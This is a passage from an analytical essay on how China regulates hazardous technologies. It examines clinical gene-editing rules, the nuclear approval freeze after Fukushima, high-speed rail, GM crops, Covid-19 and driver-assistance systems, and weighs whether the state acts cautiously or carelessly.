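By the time of these revelations, Beijing had already changed the rules. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), known as Order No. 818, took effect on 1 May 2026. It covers new techniques that act on human cells or molecules, while the drug regulator still oversees trials of ordinary drugs.

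The order limits such research to hospitals of the highest grade and requires a senior licensed doctor to lead it. Laboratory and animal studies must first show that the technique is safe and effective. Two hospital committees, one academic and one ethical, must then approve the study, and the hospital must file it with the national health department within five working days. The department has experts assess these filings. It may suspend a risky study and must stop one with major risks. Hospitals may not charge participants. After a severe reaction, they must pause the study and report the outcome of their review within five working days.

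The filing has the same Chinese name, *bei'an*, as the procedure for chatbots, but the order doesn't make a hospital wait for the national experts' opinion before it starts a study. On paper, then, the Chinese state controls the release of a chatbot more tightly than it controls the first injection of a gene editor into a child.

The penalties are much heavier than before for dangerous research, but not for silence. These are the fines where a hospital has made less than 1 million yuan from the offence, or where its gains don't affect the amount:

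| Offence | Hospital | People responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out forbidden research | 1 million to 10 million yuan and a five-year research ban | 100,000 to 200,000 yuan and a ban of ten years to life |
| Testing a technique without proof of safety from earlier studies, or without the two reviews | 500,000 to 5 million yuan and a three-year ban | 20,000 to 100,000 yuan and a five-year ban |
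| Falsifying or hiding records | 100,000 to 500,000 yuan | 10,000 to 30,000 yuan and a two-year ban |
| Failing to report a severe reaction | An order to report it, then 20,000 to 50,000 yuan if the hospital still does not | No fine or ban |

A hospital that hides a death can thus avoid any fine for not reporting it if it files a report once officials find out. The order also does not clearly require anyone to tell the public about deaths, although officials must publish the violations they punish.

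The order loosens the rules mainly by letting hospitals charge patients for a new technique once the health department approves it. A study's sponsor can apply for approval when the study is complete. The department must decide within 15 working days of receiving its experts' opinions, and must give priority to treatments for deadly diseases that have no other remedy. Techniques can therefore reach paying patients without going through the drug regulator. In 2016, by contrast, Beijing stopped hospitals from selling unproven immune-cell therapies after a student's death caused a scandal. The order also allows limited emergency use of techniques that are still under study, and leaves the armed forces to supervise military hospitals.

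### Whether the new rules would have saved Mei

Order No. 818 might have saved her, because the 81 days between the ethics committee's approval and the injection gave enough time for national reviewers to notice that the safety data were incomplete and suspend the trial. They would also have seen where the money came from, because a hospital has to submit proof of its funding. Calvin Ho, a law scholar in Australia, told McCarthy that one would hope the hospital itself would have been more careful under such rules, though he called this speculation.

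But Xinhua was already a leading hospital with an ethics committee and a qualified doctor in charge. The committee had asked the right question about safety and then approved the trial without getting an answer. A national file containing the same incomplete data would have helped only if somebody had read it promptly and been willing to offend a famous hospital. The ban on charging participants might not have stopped the parents' payments either, since they were made as donations.

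China already had a stricter route, which required approval from the national drug regulator. Xiao Xiao, who heads a Chinese gene therapy company, told National Business Daily that similar trials approved this way had caused no fatal side effects. He has a commercial interest in the reputation of approved trials, and he did not say how many patients they had treated. If he is right, Chinese officials know how to prevent many of these deaths but have let hospitals choose a faster route.

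They have reasons to keep that route open. It attracts foreign drug companies and gives patients with rare diseases a chance at treatments that no manufacturer would fund. China's share of new clinical trials worldwide rose from 1% in 2009 to 32% in 2025, close to America's 35%. The deaths now threaten some of these gains. Two American lawmakers cited the deaths in August when they urged the FDA to examine Chinese trial data more closely, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). Shanghai's tough response in November may therefore reflect as much concern for the industry's reputation as for Mei.

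Order No. 818 is nevertheless evidence against the view that Beijing acts only after a public scandal, because the State Council adopted it in September 2025, ten months before the public heard of either child. The order did originate in the He Jiankui affair, after which the health authorities drafted a regulation that, as Zhu and Moreno describe it, would have required national approval for all high-risk clinical research, including gene editing. If that rule had been in force in January 2025, Xinhua Hospital could not have gone ahead with only its own committee's approval. The government took more than six years to issue the final version. By then the industry had grown enormously, and the requirement for national approval before a trial had been replaced by a filing after the hospital's decision.

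## Nuclear power: whether the state slows a programme it wants

China was short of electricity and generated most of it from coal, so slowing nuclear power was a real sacrifice, unlike banning gene-edited babies. In March 2011, the state stopped approving new reactors five days after the earthquake that wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station. Approvals then stayed low for most of a decade, though safety was only one of the reasons.

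### The expansion and the warnings about it

In 2007 the government planned to have 40 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2020, more than four times what China then had. A large reactor supplies roughly 1 GW. Stimulus spending after the 2008 financial crisis raised these ambitions. By March 2011 the plan was for 86 GW, and some industry experts thought 100 GW was achievable (Liu 2011, *Approvals halted for new nuclear plants*). Builders started work on nine reactors in 2009 and ten in 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*.

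Several senior officials thought this was too fast. In 2009 Li Ganjie, head of the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), the nuclear regulator, told an international conference that expanding too quickly would "threaten construction quality and operation safety", as Bai and Chen reported in *China nuclear safety chief warns of over-rapid growth*. That September even the country's top energy planner, Zhang Guobao, complained of "improper" and "too fast" development in some regions, according to Planet Ark's *China Official Warns On Too Fast Nuclear Plans* (2009).

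The fullest warning came in January 2011 from the State Council Research Office, which advises the cabinet. The office wanted no more than 70 GW in operation by 2020, with another 30 GW under construction. World Nuclear News' *Maintain nuclear perspective, China told* summarises its reasoning. China's programme included 57 second-generation reactors, and no other country was still building them in such numbers. Third-generation designs, which have stronger defences against a meltdown, were expected to cut the calculated risk of an accident a hundredfold, but Chinese suppliers struggled to make good enough parts for them. Regulators lacked independence and earned less than people in the industry. Most countries had 30 to 40 regulatory staff per reactor, so a fleet of 100 would need at least 3,000, and the National Nuclear Safety Administration had 1,000.

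China's leaders therefore knew about the danger before Fukushima. Their regulator had described it almost two years earlier, and they had let construction speed up. That supports the view that the state is careless. However, the Research Office published its criticism in a magazine run by Xinhua, the state news agency, which suggests the government was not trying to hide the problem.

### What stopped on 16 March 2011 and what carried on

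The Chinese government first said that the Fukushima accident would not change its nuclear policy (Zhou, 2012, *China responds to Fukushima*). Then, on 16 March 2011, Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a State Council meeting that issued four orders, which China later listed in a report to other members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (People's Republic of China, 2012). Officials had to inspect every nuclear facility, tighten the management of running reactors, review those under construction against the most advanced standards, and suspend approvals of new projects until the country had a nuclear safety plan.

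The 13 operating reactors kept running, and construction continued on about 25 others. Work stopped on four approved reactors at Fuqing and Yangjiang that were due to start construction that year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. The freeze also covered preparatory work at new sites (Beijing Review, *China Suspends Approvals for New Nuclear Plants*, 2011).

The State Council lifted the freeze after 19 months. At the pace of 2009 and 2010, builders would have started about 15 reactors in that time. China could wait for them because the reactors already under construction would more than triple its nuclear capacity. But weak demand can't explain the freeze, since electricity consumption grew by almost 12% in 2011.

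Steve Kidd, a nuclear consultant, suggested in NS Energy that the freeze was also a way for central planners to reassert their authority over provinces, which had seen the economic development that reactors brought and were pushing hard for their own. Kidd also thought that the accident had "clearly frightened" Beijing. The two motives are difficult to separate, because a central government that wants safe reactors has to be able to refuse a province. Zhang Guobao's complaint in 2009 had also been about overeager regions.

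Slowing down also led to deaths, because coal smoke kills people every year even without an accident. Han Xiaoping of the consultancy China Energy Net wanted slower construction, but he told reporters for Reuters' *CHINA* (2011) that burning so much coal was also a great danger. A government that delays a reactor to avoid a small chance of disaster may be accepting steady deaths from coal smoke, which attract less attention.

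### What the safety review found

The review took nine months. Operators first inspected their own plants. Officials from the nuclear, energy and earthquake agencies then questioned the operators, visited the sites and brought in outside experts. They compared each plant with the rules it was licensed under, the current rules, and the latest standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body.

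The inspectors concluded that the plants largely met these standards, and every running reactor stayed open. They also found that land reclamation in Hangzhou Bay had raised the potential flood level at Qinshan, near Shanghai, above what the plant's dike could hold back, and that some plants had no guidelines for managing a severe accident. China also had a "relatively weak foundation" in assessing tsunamis, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear approvals get closer in China*. The inspectors thought the main tsunami risk came from an undersea trench near the Philippines and was too small to threaten any plant directly.

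Li, Portner and Xu list the deadlines for the repairs in *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*. By the end of 2012 operators had to waterproof openings and provide mobile generators and pumps, so that they could cool a reactor after losing all other power. Better flood defences and guidelines for severe accidents were due a year later. Under the safety plan, the work was expected to cost 80 billion yuan (about $13 billion) for 41 reactors, or around 2 billion yuan each, roughly a tenth of the price of a new reactor today.

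Regulators elsewhere were also ordering much of this. The State Council's treatment of the paperwork is more revealing. In February 2012 it refused to approve either the inspection report or the draft safety plan and asked for more work on both. Zhou points out that very few proposals that reach its executive meeting are sent back. It accepted both documents on 31 May, and the NNSA published them and invited public comment. If the leadership had wanted only a show of concern, it could have approved the first drafts and restarted the programme months earlier.

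### The restart in October 2012

When the State Council lifted the freeze, it promised a "small number" of approvals each year, allowed only third-generation designs, and restricted sites to the coast until the end of 2015. *Chinese Government Divided on Long-Term Future of Nuclear Power* (Kulacki, 2012) reported that industry representatives had hoped for a target of 80 GW by 2020, but officials told them this was excessive given the leadership's safety concerns. The new target of 58 GW, with another 30 GW under construction, was below the 86 GW planned before Fukushima but above the 40 GW planned in 2007.

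The new rules had little effect on most projects already under way. According to Zhou, the 22 second-generation reactors under construction needed only minor changes. Kidd counted four reactors approved after the freeze ended, but two of them, Fuqing 4 and Yangjiang 4, were second-generation units that had already been through the approval process before Fukushima.

Insisting on new designs brought a different risk. Tu (2011), in *A Warning for China's Nuclear Sector*, argued that nobody had tested the latest reactors enough to be confident in them, however sound their designs looked. China had already imported French, Canadian, Russian and American designs, and Tu thought it extremely dangerous to run so many types at once. Tu also doubted the plan to finish a demonstration plant by 2015 for the CAP1400, a larger Chinese version of the American AP1000. That reactor entered commercial operation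 at the end of 2024.

### The 2012 safety goals and what they allow

The 2012 safety plan comes unusually close to stating how much risk the government will accept, because it set numerical limits for new reactors. For each reactor, the annual chance of core damage, meaning that the fuel overheats and begins to melt, must be below one in 100,000, and the annual chance of a large release of radioactive material must be below one in a million.

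Suppose China runs 100 reactors for 40 years, or 4,000 reactor-years, and each carries exactly the permitted risk of core damage. The chance that at least one suffers core damage in that time is 1 − 0.99999^4,000, or about 4%. The same calculation gives about a 0.4% chance of at least one large release.

These figures are upper limits, and a good third-generation reactor should do better. If its risk is a hundred times lower, the chance of core damage somewhere in the fleet falls to about 0.04%. The historical record suggests a higher risk. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had suffered three major accidents with core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, a fleet of 100 would have a 56% chance of at least one such accident in 40 years. New Chinese reactors ought to be much safer than the ones that failed, but engineers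 can only calculate the risk of failures they have thought of. The calculation also treats reactors as independent, but at Fukushima a single tsunami led to three meltdowns.

The limits were also not very demanding. They resembled international goals for new plants, and designers had already calculated a core-damage risk of about one in 100,000 for the CPR-1000, the main second-generation type that the plan was meant to phase out. A stricter clause applied to reactors built from 2016. The Chinese text asks builders to strive to "practically eliminate" the possibility of a large release, though some English summaries word this more strongly. Beijing therefore adopted roughly the limits on nuclear risk that the world's nuclear experts already recommended.

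### Approvals and capacity since the freeze

Approvals did not settle into a steady pace after 2012. They came in bursts:

| Year | Reactors approved |
|---|---|
| 2011 | None after 16 March |
| 2012 | 4, including at least 2 approved before the freeze |
| 2013 | 0 |
| 2014 | 0 |
| 2015 | 8 |
| 2016 | 0 |
| 2017 | 0 |
| 2018 | 0 |
| 2019 | 4, or 6 with the first two CAP1400s |
| 2020 | 4 |
| 2021 | 5 |
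| 2022 | 10 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 10 |
| 2026, to 31 July | 8 |

Approvals stopped for so long after 2012 that the government had to announce for a second time that they would resume. Enerdata's *China will resume approval for coastal nuclear projects* reports that the planning agency was preparing to approve coastal plants again when China had 23 running reactors. The government later went three years without approving any, although its plan called for six to eight approvals a year from 2016 to 2020.

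Capacity missed every target set after Fukushima:

| End of year | Target (GW) | Result (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 | About 27 |
| 2020 | 58 | About 50 |
| 2025 | 70 | About 62 |
| 2030 | 110 | Not yet known |

Peachey reported the target for 2015, and the World Nuclear Association gives the later ones. China missed each target, though it added more nuclear capacity in these years than any other country. Officials did not start a crash programme to catch up, which suggests that the state limits what it will do to meet a target.

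The programme is moving very quickly again. In April 2026 the NNSA counted 62 operable reactors, 39 under construction and 11 approved, as Lin (2026) reported in *China Is on Track to Being World's Top Nuclear Energy Producer*. China accounted for more than half of the nuclear capacity under construction worldwide. On 31 July the State Council approved eight more reactors, six of the Chinese Hualong One type and two CAP1400s, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026). They were the first batch under the new Five-Year Plan. A professor quoted in China Daily's *8 new nuclear reactors given full approval* (2026) said construction was entering a stage of "large-scale, batched and normalized development".

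China would have to finish nearly everything in progress to reach 110 GW by 2030. At the end of 2025 it had about 62 GW running and 43 GW under construction, 105 GW in total. Few of the reactors approved in 2026 could be ready in time.

That fleet is about the size that the State Council Research Office was willing to accept for 2020, so China reached it some five years later than even its cautious advisers envisaged. China is again approving reactors about as fast as builders were starting them in 2010. Conditions have improved since then, as the industry now builds mainly a few standard designs and Chinese factories can make the main components for more than ten reactors a year. Staffing is still a worry. An IAEA team that reviewed the regulator in July 2025 found significant progress but stressed that the regulator's staff had to grow along with the industry.

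### Why approvals nearly stopped

Safety explains the freeze and part of the two years without approvals that followed. The State Council had insisted on third-generation designs, which ruled out the reactor that Chinese companies knew best. The two main companies, CNNC and CGN, each had their own replacement, and the government made them merge the designs into the Hualong One. Until that was ready, the government had little to approve apart from imported models. Demand was still growing well in 2013, so the lack of approvals that year looks like a consequence of the safety rule.

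The later gap has more to do with demand for electricity. Consumption grew by only about 0.5% in 2015, when China already had too many power stations. The Five-Year Plan for 2016–2020 cancelled or postponed about 150 GW of coal projects, and a government cutting coal plants for lack of demand has little reason to approve reactors quickly. But by 2018 consumption was growing by more than 8% a year, and the State Council still approved no new reactors that year.

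Trouble with the imported designs best fits the timing of the pause in approvals. The first AP1000s, at Sanmen and Haiyang, were due to start in 2013 and 2014 but did not run until 2018. Kyodo News' *Over 200 defects, concerns found at Chinese nuclear plants* describes faults in the thickness and curvature of their main pipes, and the coolant pumps also caused long delays. Construction of the CAP1400 waited partly for engineers to solve the pump problem. Approvals resumed in 2019, within months of the first AP1000s entering service.

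Waiting to see whether a new reactor works before ordering more is a kind of caution, even if officials were also considering cost. But they did not always wait. The State Council approved four Hualong Ones in 2019, although the first reactor of that type did not enter commercial service until 2021.

Local opposition mattered much less for coastal plants, since most provinces were competing for them. But protests stopped other nuclear projects, including a fuel factory in Guangdong in 2013 and a proposed spent-fuel reprocessing site in Jiangsu in 2016. The World Nuclear Association says a local government's objections have also held up two small reactors in Fujian.

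The conditional view explains the whole period better than its rivals. Fear of an accident began the slowdown, and a power surplus then made it easy to prolong. In 2020 China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060, and in the autumn of 2021 power cuts shut factories across the country. Annual approvals doubled in 2022. The initial halt fits the conditional view less well, because the leadership stopped approvals in a year when it badly needed electricity and no Chinese reactor had caused a disaster. The leadership usually waits for a visible harm before intervening, but in this case a harm abroad was enough.

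### Inland plants and the Atomic Energy Law

Before Fukushima, China was preparing three inland sites, in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi, for four AP1000s each. None has a reactor today. The formal bar on inland plants ran only to the end of 2015, but it remains in practice. The next Five-Year Plan called for active preparation of inland plants, but the State Council never approved one. The 2021–2025 plan promoted only "coastal nuclear power", in the translation published by the IAEA, and all eight reactors approved in July 2026 are in coastal provinces (China Economic Review, *China approves eight new nuclear reactors*, 2026).

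The main objection to inland plants is that an accident could poison a river. The Guardian's *China warned over 'insane' plans for new nuclear power plants* (2015) quotes the physicist He Zuoxiu, who warned that hundreds of millions of people drink from the rivers concerned. Inland plants also need cooling water during droughts. Kidd doubted the official reasons and thought the earthquake risk at these sites was little more than an excuse for slowing down. He expected the plants to win approval eventually, but more than a decade later they haven't, even though power companies want them and CNNC has signed agreements to build small reactors in several inland provinces.

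The restriction on inland reactors is some of the best evidence for the cautious-state view. It has survived a power shortage, a climate pledge and a change of leadership, and it is stricter than practice in the United States or France, where most reactors stand inland. But it holds the programme back only modestly while good coastal sites remain, so the state's caution will face a better test when those sites start to run out.

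The Atomic Energy Law, in force since January 2026, does not settle the future of the bar on inland plants, which came from State Council plans and which the State Council can end without changing any statute. The law is China's first general one on atomic energy and covers research, fuel, civilian uses, exports and oversight. A draft was already with a ministry in 2012, when Zhou expected it to provide a legal basis for all nuclear activities. The law supplements the Nuclear Safety Law of 2017, which already governed reactor licensing. It keeps the basic division of power, in which the State Council decides whether a project goes ahead and the NNSA licenses each stage from site selection to operation.

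The NNSA also remains part of the environment ministry. In January 2011 the Research Office asked for an independent regulator directly under the State Council, and Li and colleagues repeated the request after the freeze. Beijing hired more inspectors and spent billions on pumps and sea walls, but it didn't create a regulator with the standing to oppose the rest of the government.

### Damaged fuel at Taishan

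In June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome had written to the US Department of Energy for permission to use American expertise to help the Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong. Framatome, a French company, had supplied the plant's technology, a French design called the EPR. The company warned of an "imminent radiological threat" and alleged that the Chinese regulator was raising the permitted radiation level outside the plant so that the reactor could keep running.

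Two days later the environment ministry said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged casings, which had let radioactive gas into the cooling water. It said that nothing had leaked into the environment, and denied that the regulator had raised the radiation limit outside the plant. The regulator, it said, had only reviewed a limit on gas in the cooling water. EDF, the French utility that owns 30% of the plant, had known about rising gas levels since October 2020. In July 2021 EDF said that in France it would have shut the reactor down to find the cause. CGN, the plant's Chinese operator, shut it down about a week later, and it stayed off for more than a year.

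The episode is weak evidence of recklessness, because no one is known to have been hurt and reactors in many countries run safely with a few leaking rods. It is stronger evidence about disclosure. The operator, the regulator and the French partner all knew about the damage, but the public heard of it about eight months after EDF did, and only because a foreign company's letter reached a foreign broadcaster. The ministry then quickly gave precise figures. As with Mei's death in Shanghai, exposure led the authorities to release information they could have released earlier.

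But Taishan does not show officials hiding bad news from their superiors, the kind of concealment Drexel and Kelley fear most. The regulator knew enough to argue about limits. Kyodo News found at least 200 cases of defects and other trouble in the regulator's reports from 2011 to 2024, including substandard concrete at Taishan and an object left inside a reactor at Fuqing. In one report the regulator blamed a deformed tank at the Hongyanhe plant on the operator's "lack of safety awareness". According to Hwang's *Fourth Nuclear Accident Near West Sea*, the regulator also announced in November 2021 that a minor incident had shut down a reactor in Jiangsu the month before.

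The government also conceded, in a white paper reported by The Nanfang, that its nuclear emergency response had "certain inadequacies" in technology, equipment and staff. Chinese authorities seem much more willing to disclose general shortcomings and minor faults than an ongoing problem at a particular plant.

### How other countries responded to Fukushima

China was the only major nuclear country to suspend approvals of new plants, according to the Belfer Center's *China’s Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* (2012). That is true but flattering, because other countries had different decisions to make. Germany had already banned new reactors, and Japan's most urgent problem was what to do with the ones it had:

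| Country | Running reactors | New reactors | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | All stayed on during the inspection | No approvals for 19 months, while about 25 units stayed under construction | Gained staff but stayed inside a ministry |
| United States | All stayed on, with orders to add backup equipment | Licensed four in early 2012 | Already independent |
| Germany | Shut the seven oldest within days and the last three in 2023 | Already banned | No comparable change |
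| Japan | All off by May 2012, with only a few restarts in the years that followed | Plans largely halted | Replaced by a new, more independent body in 2012 |

The United States is the most useful comparison, because both countries wanted to build the same new reactor, the AP1000. In February 2012, while Chinese approvals were frozen, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted 4–1 to license two of them in Georgia. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would adopt the lessons of Fukushima before it opened. Beijing was more cautious about new reactors than Washington, but it also had far more to review, with some 25 reactors under construction and dozens more planned.

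Germany and Japan gave up much more than China because they lost electricity from existing reactors, while China lost only what its unbuilt reactors would have produced. German leaders faced a large anti-nuclear movement and an important state election within weeks. Japanese reactors that closed for routine inspections could not easily reopen without local politicians' consent, and courts later stopped some of them too. Beijing faced much weaker pressure of this kind, which makes its freeze look more like the leadership's own choice.

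After the accident, Japan also replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent commission, while China kept its existing arrangement. The old Japanese agency had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and investigators blamed that for some of the failures at Fukushima. China's regulator was already in a different ministry from the one promoting reactors, but it still answers to the same cabinet that sets the targets and approves the plants.

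## Whether these three cases represent China's wider record

With only three cases, the choice of cases can influence the conclusion. Drexel and Kelley chose the Great Leap Forward, SARS and a train crash, among others, and concluded that the Chinese state was careless. Another writer could conclude that it was cautious by choosing the halted Ant share sale, the freeze on new reactors and China's long refusal to grow genetically modified rice, and both accounts could be factually accurate.

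As an invented example of how large the effect can be, suppose China has faced 30 decisions about hazardous technologies and held back in ten of them. Someone who picked three at random would get three cases of restraint only about 3% of the time (10/30 × 9/29 × 8/28 ≈ 0.03), while someone looking for restraint would find three every time.

This can happen without any dishonesty. Accidents are reported and bans are documented, but few people study a technology that the state allowed and that never hurt anyone. A fairer test would take every technology that official advisers called dangerous in, say, 2005, and track what happened to each one.

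An easier check is to look at four more decisions, on high-speed trains, genetically modified (GM) crops, Covid-19 and driver-assistance software. These aren't a random sample either, since three are well known because people died. But the train crash and the pandemic come from Drexel and Kelley's own list, so nobody can have picked them to make Beijing look good.

### High-speed rail after the Wenzhou crash

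On 23 July 2011 one high-speed train ran into another near the eastern city of Wenzhou. The crash killed 40 people, injured 172 and cost more than $30 million, according to Yang and Cao's *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (2012). On 10 August Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a meeting that called for safety checks on every high-speed line. Trains designed for 350 km/h would run at 300, according to Ni's *After Wenzhou Train Wreck, China to Implement Universal Slowdown*. The railways minister, Sheng Guangzu, suspended all new projects during the checks, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China to slow its high-speed trains*.

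China had begun to slow its trains before the fatal crash, and the crash made that gradual change of policy urgent. Sheng had argued for lower speeds since he took over in February, and the Associated Press (2011) noted that top speeds had come down in April.

Drexel and Kelley focus on the wreckage buried after the Wenzhou crash. But in December the government published a 50-page report on the crash, about three months late. Railway Gazette reported that investigators found "serious design flaws" in the signalling and blamed 54 people, including a former minister. Shine's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash* says they also criticised the railways ministry for failing to release information in time. Public anger probably forced much of this candour, but a government that only wanted people to forget would have published less. In 2013 the government abolished the railways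 ministry and separated the regulator from the train operator, a bigger reform than it has ever made to nuclear regulation.

Caution only partly explains why construction slowed afterwards. Yang and Cao point out that the ministry was deep in debt and a financing crisis was already delaying construction. Lower top speeds would also have done little to prevent a collision caused by faulty signals and bad management. The government kept its plan for the network, and in September 2017, six years after the speed cut, it let trains between Beijing and Shanghai run at 350 km/h again.

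### Genetically modified crops

China approved insect-resistant cotton after only two years, and farmers have grown it since 1997. According to research cited in *Global Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops Amid the Gene Edited Crop Boom*, approval was fast mainly because GM crops were not yet controversial anywhere.

Rice was different. On 22 October 2009 the agriculture ministry issued safety certificates for two kinds of rice with a bacterial gene that protects the plants from caterpillars, which meant regulators considered them as safe as ordinary rice for people and the environment. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* describes an unusual outcry that followed, mostly from scholars in the humanities and social sciences. The certificates lapsed in 2014 and the ministry renewed them until the end of 2019, but in that time it never allowed farmers to grow the rice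 commercially.

Jin, Drabik and colleagues (2019) estimate in *The Cost of Postponement of Bt Rice Commercialization in China* that the delay cost about $12 billion a year. They assume that farmers would have planted Bt rice on more than half of the land within about three years, so the cost would have been lower if shoppers had refused to buy it. They blame the delay largely on public distrust and the government's reluctance to be the first in the world to commercialise it.

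The rice case is therefore poor evidence that Beijing fears dangerous technology, because its own regulators had found no danger. Political risk held it back, and red tape also played a part. According to *Initiating the commercialization of genetically modified staple crops in China* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a new variety needs a separate approval after its safety certificate, and for years the approval rules covered no GM plants except cotton. Enforcement in the countryside was also weak, with a maximum fine of about $6,900 for growing GM crops illegally and too few local inspectors.

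The government began to relent in 2021 with trials of GM maize and soybeans, and in 2022 it wrote the missing approval rules. The trials still covered only about 267,000 hectares in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *6 things to know about China’s GM food development*. In *China ramps up GM corn planting*, Chu and Cao (2025) expected GM maize alone to reach as much as 3.3 million hectares, though they still described tight state controls. In a small sign of the change, the ministry's latest list of approved varieties dropped a sentence telling growers to keep to the state's planting arrangements, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *New Genetically Modified Corn and Soybean Variety Registration List Published* (2025).

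China's leaders allowed this opening because they had come to see the country's heavy dependence on imported soybeans as a strategic weakness, not because of any new finding about safety.

### Covid-19

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned fellow doctors in a private chat group about a SARS-like illness. Four days later the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. Xi Jinping later said he had given instructions about the outbreak on 7 January 2020, but officials did not tell the public until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Three days later the government locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million. China's leaders therefore knew something was wrong almost two weeks before the public got a clear warning, although outsiders can't tell how much local officials had told these leaders.

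In July 2020 the government began giving Chinese vaccines to medical workers, border staff and other selected groups, before the final trials had shown whether the vaccines worked. Nearly a million people had received one manufacturer's vaccines by November. American and British regulators waited for trial results, which came at the end of the year. China had very few infections by that summer, so most of the people vaccinated had little to gain from taking the risk. The risk was fairly modest, since the main vaccines used an old and well-understood method, and the decision seems to have turned out well.

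The state then tolerated almost no infections for more than two years. In the spring of 2022 it confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months, and the national economy grew by only about 3% that year. In late November a fire in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese blamed the Covid controls for trapping the victims, and protests broke out in several cities. On 7 December the government dropped most of the controls.

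The government had not prepared for the consequences. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the next five weeks, while researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January.

The virus was already spreading quickly in November, so officials might not have been able to contain it for much longer. But they'd had vaccines for almost two years and could have vaccinated more old people before reopening. The lack of preparation is therefore better evidence of carelessness than the decision to reopen is. The episode fits Angela Huyue Zhang's description of regulators who do too little and then too much, except that here officials then did too little again.

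### Driver assistance after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Caixin Global's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi’s EV Ambitions* (2025) reported Xiaomi's statement that the car had been travelling at 116 km/h under its driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. The driver took over seconds before the impact.

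Two agencies had already issued a notice on driver assistance and remote software updates on 25 February, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. Regulators had begun work on a mandatory safety standard in March 2024, as The Star's *China drafts rules for driver assistance systems to boost safety* (2025) reported. These dates suggest that Beijing does not always wait for a scandal before acting. But carmakers had been moving faster. In February 2025 the largest, BYD, put free "smart driving" features into at least 21 models, the cheapest of them priced below $10,000.

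The industry ministry summoned nearly 60 industry representatives on 16 April. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans ‘smart, autonomous’ driving terms from car ads* (2025), the ministry banned the words "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements and told companies to stop testing software on customers' cars through unapproved remote updates. In September Xiaomi had to recall 116,887 cars and fixed them with an approved update. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes the regulator's finding that the software might not give drivers enough warning in extreme situations.

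The crash also delayed the next generation of the technology, known as Level 3, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in some conditions. The state-owned carmaker Changan was due to start the first official tests in April, but a source told Reuters that the authorities had paused them and hoped to approve a Level 3 car in 2026. Yet officials were also pressing carmakers to deploy such systems quickly, according to TimesLIVE's *China seeks safe and quick progress on assisted driving technology* (2025). Changan and a second company received permits on 15 December 2025, sooner than the source had expected. Beijing Review's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025) reports that Changan's car could drive itself only in traffic jams, in a single lane and at up to 50 km/h.

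The mandatory standard has taken longer. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) announced it in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, 21 months after the crash. Beijing regulated how these systems were advertised and updated while they spread, and by the time of the announcement about 70% of new passenger cars had them.

Regulators imposed a similar pause on robotaxis in 2026. On the evening of 31 March, about 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, some with passengers inside and traffic rushing past. One passenger made more than 20 calls before customer service answered, the news site ifeng reported. Regulators stopped issuing new licences across the country, and Baidu's shares fell 3.9%, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). By late July the authorities were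 granting permits again, as San Vicente reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026), and by 3 August Baidu was back in parts of Wuhan. Regulators had stopped the whole industry's expansion over an outage that mostly stranded people, and let it resume within about three months.

### The seven cases together

| Case | Did the state act before or after harm? | Was the harm public? | What did restraint cost? | How long did it last? |
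|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Before any serious harm in China | No serious harm known | Compliance work and some delayed launches | Since August 2023 |
| Embryo editing | After the births of 2018, though weak rules already forbade them | Yes, worldwide | Almost nothing | Criminal ban since 2021 |
| Nuclear power | Before any known disaster in China, after one in Japan | Yes, abroad | About 15 reactor starts postponed, and more coal burned | 19 months, then few approvals until 2019; inland sites still barred in practice |
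| High-speed rail | After 40 deaths, though the first speed cuts came earlier | Yes | Slower journeys and suspended projects | New projects: during the checks. Top speeds: six years |
| GM food crops | Before | No harm known | About $12 billion a year for rice, by one estimate | About 12 years until the first maize and soybean trials |
| Covid-19 | After the virus had spread | Officials played it down for about three weeks | Long lockdowns and weak growth in 2022 | Almost three years |
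| Driver assistance | Update rules a month before the crash, most other steps after it | Yes | Costlier updates and a delay to Level 3 | About eight months for Level 3; the update rules remain |

The seven cases in the table support the careless-state view less than Drexel and Kelley's examples do. The state eventually imposed real limits in all seven, and in several it began doing so before the event that made the subject famous. The publicity column, however, partly reflects the selection problem. The public found out in every listed case where people came to harm, but the table could not include harms that stayed hidden.

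Embryo editing is the only one of these technologies that China has given up outright, and it loses almost nothing from the ban. It usually just delayed the others. The pauses in self-driving cars, where Chinese companies are competing hard with American ones, lasted three to eight months. China held back GM rice, which no rival was selling, for more than a decade. This is roughly what the conditional view predicts, though a stalled taxi is also less serious than a reactor meltdown and might warrant a shorter pause.

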